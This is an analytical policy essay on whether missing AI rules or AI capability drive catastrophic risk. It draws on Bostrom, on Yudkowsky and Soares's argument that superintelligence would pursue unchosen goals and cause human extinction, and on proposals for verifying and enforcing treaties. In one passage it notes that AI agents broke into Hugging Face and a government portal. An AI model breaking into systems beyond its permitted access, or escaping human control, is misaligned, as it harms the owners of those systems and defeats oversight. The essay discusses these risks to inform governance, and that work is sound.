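The best argument for ranking AI competition first is that it could be a risk factor, meaning a condition that makes several disasters more likely. In *The Precipice*, Ord guessed that one such factor, the prospect of war between great powers, accounts for about a tenth of existential risk over the next century, or more than one percentage point. He put the direct risks from nuclear war and from climate change at about one in 1,000 each. On his figures, a risk factor can matter more than most of the disasters on the usual lists.

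The threat from AI may also be easier to reduce. Nearly everyone contributes to climate change, and nine countries have nuclear weapons, but a few companies in two countries build almost all frontier systems. Willis's claim is most convincing as a claim about where effort would help most, but it depends on an agreement being possible, which the talks so far have barely begun to test.

However, Ord's example can also be used to argue against ranking the AI race first. If hostility between great powers makes the race dangerous, the hostility should rank above the race, and the Bulletin's board comes close to that view. Better relations would directly reduce the risk of nuclear war and make shared AI rules easier to reach, while AI rules alone would leave nuclear arsenals in place.

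The more basic objection is that nuclear arsenals can do their harm today. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, and roughly 2,000 of them are on high alert. They could kill millions of people without any scientific breakthrough if the military obeyed an order to use them. Occasions for such an order also keep arising. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026) counts three regions where armies fought in 2025 with nuclear weapons in the background. By contrast, the worst confirmed AI incidents of 2026 exposed some data and embarrassed several companies. For the next few years, then, nuclear war has the stronger claim to be ranked as the greatest threat, though AI competition may help make it more likely.

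## Whether missing rules matter more than capability

Willis's fifth premise is that the danger comes more from missing rules than from the technology. The governance gap is the difference between the rules and enforcement in place and those needed to keep risk at an accepted level. The premise is true if governments closing this gap, with AI capability unchanged, would lower risk more than limiting capability as far as is feasible, with the rules unchanged.

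In the claim that missing rules matter more than capability, "rules" has to mean rules about how people build, test and use AI. A treaty that caps capability is also a rule, but if it counted here, any reduction in risk from limiting capability would be attributed to rules, and the claim could hardly be false.

### How two causes share a risk

The table gives invented figures for the risk of a catastrophe.

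| | Strong rules | Weak rules |
|---|---|---|
| Low capability | 1% | 2% |
| High capability | 4% | 12% |

Suppose a world with high capability and weak rules faces a 12% risk. Strong rules would cut the risk to 4%, a reduction of 8 points, and low capability would cut it to 2%, a reduction of 10. Capability therefore matters slightly more on these figures, but the two reductions can't be treated as separate shares of the risk, because they add up to 18 points and the whole risk is only 12.

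The sum is too large because it double-counts disasters that need both causes. High capability alone adds 3 points to the 1% baseline, and weak rules alone add 1, for a total of 5%. The other 7 points appear only when both causes are present, so they can't be attributed to either alone. An analyst could split them evenly, but that is only a convention.

The answer also depends on the starting conditions. Strong rules remove 8 points when capability is high but only 1 when it is low. Rules become more valuable as systems become more capable, which is a good reason to want them but doesn't show that they matter more than capability.

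Feasibility can reverse the result. If the strictest limit anyone could impose on capability brought the risk down only to 7%, it would remove 5 points, less than strong rules would. But if governments could also close only half the gap, rules would remove 4 points, less than the capability limit. Willis doesn't estimate how far capability could be limited or how much of the gap governments could close.

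Both changes start from the same place, so the premise holds if powerful AI under strong rules is safer than limited AI under weak rules. In the table it is more dangerous, with a risk of 4% against 2%. Most of the disagreement is about the 4% figure, the danger that remains when people build powerful AI carefully.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone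 condemns, and nothing reliably solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

Under this hypothesis, the danger comes from a capability combined with a weak world order, as it does for Willis. It doesn't establish which matters more, and Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. His types of vulnerability are more useful here because rules between governments would help with only some of them. The last column below is a judgement based on his descriptions.

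| What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Would an agreement between governments help? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | Only if each state could also police its own people very closely |
| Powerful actors have an incentive to do enormous damage | A nuclear first strike that would succeed | Yes |
| Many small harms add up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Yes |
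| A technology carries a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | No, because cooperating governments would have gone ahead too |

An AI race could fit the second row. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it wouldn't. Bostrom imagines that the scientists had instead found a 1% chance and needed ten more years of study. They would have wanted to wait, but might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Germany wouldn't wait. Better relations between the powers would have removed the reason to take that risk. If AI developers underestimate the danger, however, the fourth row applies, and cooperation helps only if it leads them to study the danger more closely.

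A published model that made it easy to produce a deadly pathogen would belong in the first row. Promises between the US and China would not stop a small group that had already downloaded it. Bostrom thinks general protection against such inventions would require ubiquitous, real-time worldwide surveillance, which goes far beyond anything Willis proposes.

### Evidence from nuclear weapons and the Anthropic dispute

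The risk of nuclear war hasn't simply risen and fallen with the size of arsenals. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today, but few experts would say that the danger has fallen by as much. Many strategists believe that relations between the superpowers became more stable in the mid-1960s, while the arsenals were still growing, because each side now had weapons that would survive a surprise attack. Agreements also helped. The 1972 treaty on missile defences, for example, stopped either side from building a shield that might have tempted it to strike first.

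This history supports Willis less than it seems to. Missile submarines, which made retaliation more certain, were a new technology. The 1972 treaty was a rule, but it worked by limiting a capability. Bostrom gives treaties only part of the credit for keeping the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. He calls it lucky that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. If a battery and a pane of glass had been enough to make a bomb, the same treaties would probably have failed.

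Willis's evidence is a dispute inside the United States. According to Willis, Anthropic refused to let the government use its systems for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and asked for explicit guarantees in its contract. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had previously used only for foreign adversaries, and banned federal agencies from using its products. Within hours OpenAI had made a deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal looked "rushed".

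The dispute shows that Americans had not settled who decides how the military may use AI. Anthropic tried to set the limit by contract because no law did, and it lost a customer. The government was less hostile to the technology. According to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*, the Treasury secretary later praised the company's new model as a step that would keep America ahead of China. In November he announced that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in major military actions, which is close to one of the limits Anthropic had asked for.

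This is good evidence that a governance gap exists, but it does little to show how much of the risk comes from that gap. It also complicates Willis's plan to start with domestic guardrails and build outward, because two presidents reached a vague understanding on military AI before Congress had passed a law on the issue that divided Anthropic and the Pentagon.

### The case for putting capability first

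Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute attribute almost all of the danger to capability. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that any superintelligence built with today's methods would pursue goals its developers had not chosen, and that everyone would die as a result, whatever the builder's nationality or intentions.

Someone who agrees might replace the bottom row of the earlier table with 95% under strong rules and 98% under weak ones. Rules on testing and use would then remove 3 points, and staying at low capability would remove 96. The weak point of the argument is the claim that careful developers would almost certainly fail too. If another decade of safety research could make superintelligence controllable, rules that provided that time would remove much more than 3 points. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody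 is close to solving the problem and that a failed attempt leaves no second chance, but they don't say it is insoluble.

They also need rules more than most people do, because they want an international ban. They reject Willis's premise only when "rules" means rules for building superintelligence carefully.

Bessent draws the opposite lesson from the importance of capability. He said on 20 November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, Reuters reported. Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos* also reports his claim that every AI-based attack seen today comes from Chinese models. That is wrong as stated, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal, although he may have meant only deliberate attacks.

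His argument doesn't depend on that claim. A defender with the better model can find and repair flaws before attackers get a model good enough to exploit them. But this lead protects only those who install the repairs in time. If Chinese models are six months behind and a hospital takes nine months to install a repair, the hospital is exposed for three months. A lead also doesn't reduce the risk of accidents in American laboratories.

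A lead in capability can also leak to rivals. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. If the accusation is right, an American firm loses part of its lead whenever it sells access to its best model.

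Bessent's view also shows that the effect of capability on a country's safety depends on who has it. More capable American systems may make Americans safer from Chinese ones, while officials in Beijing see the same systems as the threat. Each government can therefore believe that capability protects people while leaving the world as a whole in more danger.

### Resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt both diagnoses. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. New methods may appear quickly, but firms and governments take years or decades to build products around them and change their own practices, which gives people many chances to notice and correct problems. A system's power to do harm also depends on what people connect it to and let it decide.

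Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning the ability to limit harm and recover from it. A bank can require a second approval for large payments, and a power company can keep manual controls. Such measures work whether the attacker uses an American model or a Chinese one, and no country has to wait for another to agree. They oppose keeping powerful models in a few hands, partly because a society that relies on secrecy will be unprepared when a model leaks.

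A country that can absorb more failures needs fewer rules to keep risk at an accepted level, so resilience narrows the governance gap even if nobody writes a new rule. Resilience suits fraud and most cyberattacks, and Hugging Face's recovery in July supports this approach. It is weaker against an engineered pandemic, which could kill millions before vaccines were ready, and it can't help after a permanent loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor think a permanent loss of control is much less likely than Yudkowsky and Soares do, which explains most of the disagreement between the two pairs.

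### Whether governments could close the gap

Even if the lack of rules causes most of the danger, it is a poor target for policy if nobody can fix it. Chatham House argues that enforceable agreements are out of reach for now, because the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty when it can choose to regulate at home, and China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Nothing the two powers agreed in the autumn includes such access. Chatham House expects a lasting system to emerge only in response to a crisis, when doing nothing would be worse for governments than cooperating.

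Others think too much attention goes to these two countries. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, describes a study of 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO and the African Union. The bodies had similar priorities even where their methods differed. For example, Southeast Asian governments want citizens to know when AI affects a decision about them, while Asia-Pacific economies rely on officials who authorise a system before its use. Turbov considers these shared priorities sturdier than a negotiated treaty because they don't depend on good relations between governments. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, likewise expected many overlapping institutions instead of one.

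These rules may well reduce ordinary harms. But none of the shared priorities, such as data protection, retraining workers and uses in health, would stop a dangerous training run in California or Hangzhou. Klein and Patrick also warn that overlapping bodies let a dissatisfied power choose whichever one suits it, or set up a rival.

### What inspectors would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, sets out what inspectors would need to establish. It covers only very large projects, which use thousands of AI chips for several months.

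| What inspectors need to know | How they could find out |
|---|---|
| Developers trained their models as they claim | Repeat random parts of the training |
| The models pass the agreed tests | Run the tests in a secure facility |
| Known data centres do no undeclared work | Record the traffic between chips and measure power use |
| Nobody has a hidden data centre | Intelligence work, satellite images, interviews and whistleblowers |

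The first check could work as follows. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals during training and gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each, a short code that changes if the file changes but reveals nothing useful about its contents. The inspectors later pick some intervals at random. A small group of computers that both sides guard repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and the result should match the fingerprint. If the developer had falsified 5% of the intervals and the inspectors repeated 50, their chance of catching at least one would be

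1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

They would still need a way to detect code and data designed to fool the test, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

Power use offers a cruder check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors count a data centre's chips by their individual identifiers and compare the electricity the site should need with what it draws. Suppose an owner declares 10,000 chips, each using 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. The site should draw 14 megawatts at full load. A reading of 15.4 megawatts would suggest about 1,000 undeclared chips. However, a 3% error in the estimate could hide 300 chips, and an owner could hide more by leaving declared chips idle.

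Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations on its own. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were independent, three layers would catch 88% of violations and all six would catch 98%. In practice, several layers could fail together, because a government that controls the site may also control the staff and the suppliers.

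The half that relies on people could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical half until much more research is done.

Each side would also have secrets to protect. American officials who accuse Chinese firms of copying models will not want Chinese inspectors near the weights, and both governments may run military or intelligence work in the same buildings. A jointly guarded facility that reports only "passed" or "failed" would reduce this problem, but each side would then have to trust the facility's chips and software.

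Even perfect checks show only that a developer has followed a rule, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that choosing rules that reduce the danger is a separate problem. The rules must also be written before anyone can check compliance, and Trump admitted that he and Xi had not defined their planned guardrails, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

### A treaty against large training runs

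*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafts a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and monitor many smaller ones. The limit is about a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep the hardware at a monitored site. At a realistic 4 × 10^14 calculations per second per chip, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the 10^24 limit.

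People could go on using existing services such as ChatGPT, so inspectors would have to distinguish running a model from training a new one. The treaty's technical body could hinder training by slowing the connections between chips, since a large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, while a few chips can answer a user's question by themselves. The body could also limit how fast the chips calculate or read their memory.

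This distinction has become harder to draw. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of answers and the developer adjusts its weights according to how good they were, so much of the work looks like ordinary use. Better algorithms would also let developers do more with 10^24 calculations each year, which is why the proposal restricts some AI research. Enforcing that would mean monitoring what scientists study and publish, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

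The American public may be more open to such a treaty than its government. Roussel and colleagues cite a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for that position, and people who agree with it in a poll may not accept the sacrifices it would require.

If the treaty worked, it would lower risk mostly by limiting capability. Its success would therefore show that an agreement is valuable, but it would not confirm Willis's premise.

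### The Biological Weapons Convention as a warning

The Biological Weapons Convention is the hardest precedent for supporters of shared rules. Signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, it bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, much of it behind a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme.

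In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it. They learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that the inspections would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets.

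A promise without checks therefore failed for well over a decade, and a defector revealed the scale of the cheating after satellites and diplomats had failed to. This offers some support for whistleblower programmes, but if a treaty depends on one defector, cheating can continue for a long time before that person comes forward.

AI development is currently easier to inspect than germ weapons work, because frontier developers still need large data centres, while a weapons laboratory can be small and look like a vaccine factory. If better algorithms remove that need, AI will become similarly hard to inspect. Being deceived about AI could also be more dangerous. The United States gave up germ weapons but still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, whereas a state that stopped developing AI might have no equivalent protection if its rival secretly gained a decisive lead.

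### Cheating, incumbents and concentrated power

A government gains from cheating if the prize is large and the risk of discovery is small. Let *G* be the gain from cheating undetected and *P* the penalty if it comes to light. Cheating doesn't pay when the chance of detection is above

*G*/(*G* + *P*)

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty for being caught, inspectors need to catch half of all violations to deter it, and if the gain is nine times the penalty, they need to catch 90%. People who believe that superintelligence would bring lasting dominance should therefore demand nearly perfect verification, while those who expect a modest advantage can accept much less. Inspectors also have to be quick, since a cheat who escapes notice for even six months could build up a large lead.

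Another objection is that rules protect whoever is already ahead. If every developer had to spend $20 million a year on compliance, a company with $20 billion in revenue would lose 0.1% of it and one with $40 million would lose half. Rules that apply only to projects with thousands of chips avoid most of this problem, since small companies don't run such projects. The objection is harder to answer when countries raise it. Beijing would have reason to refuse a cap on AI development at today's level, because it would preserve the American lead, and it would be difficult to persuade Washington to accept a cap that let China catch up first. Countries with no frontier developers could lose their chance to have any, and the African Union already insists on helping to write global rules.

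Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also concentrate power. A chip that reports its activity to inspectors could also report it to a secret police, and inspectors who can disable a chip can use that power against its owner. They suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement. But if all of them must agree, a country accused of cheating can veto its own punishment, and if a majority is enough, some members can use the system against a rival. Checks that only report violations are safer than checks that also punish them, but governments must then decide on a penalty after a violation, when one of them may already have gained the advantage.

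### Whether near-parity makes agreement easier

ISS African Futures' *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* argues that the narrow gap between the United States and China is good news. It puts the gap at seven months, or 2.7% in model performance, and calls this essentially parity. It cites nuclear weapons as a precedent. The only country to use them did so while no other country had them, and the superpowers negotiated controls after the Soviet Union had caught up.

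Bessent believes nearly the reverse. In May he said Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Roussel and colleagues also give a reason to worry about parity. In their model, two states are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level, because a small gain in speed can decide who wins.

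The nuclear record partly supports both sides. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to freeze their missile launchers in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. But they had agreed to a hotline and a ban on most nuclear tests in 1963, when the United States had several times as many warheads. Parity seems to matter more for limits than for communication, because countries of any strength can share a telephone line, but a country finds it hard to accept limits that make it give up a lead or stay behind.

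Parity can make a cap easier to negotiate, because two equal powers can accept the same limit without either losing its position. It can also make the cap more tempting to break, since either power would need only a little secret progress to get ahead, and so fast inspections matter more. But China is far from parity in chips. A limit on computing power at today's level would lock in an American advantage of roughly 16 to 1, and a limit on what models can do would leave the United States with much more hardware to use if the agreement collapsed.
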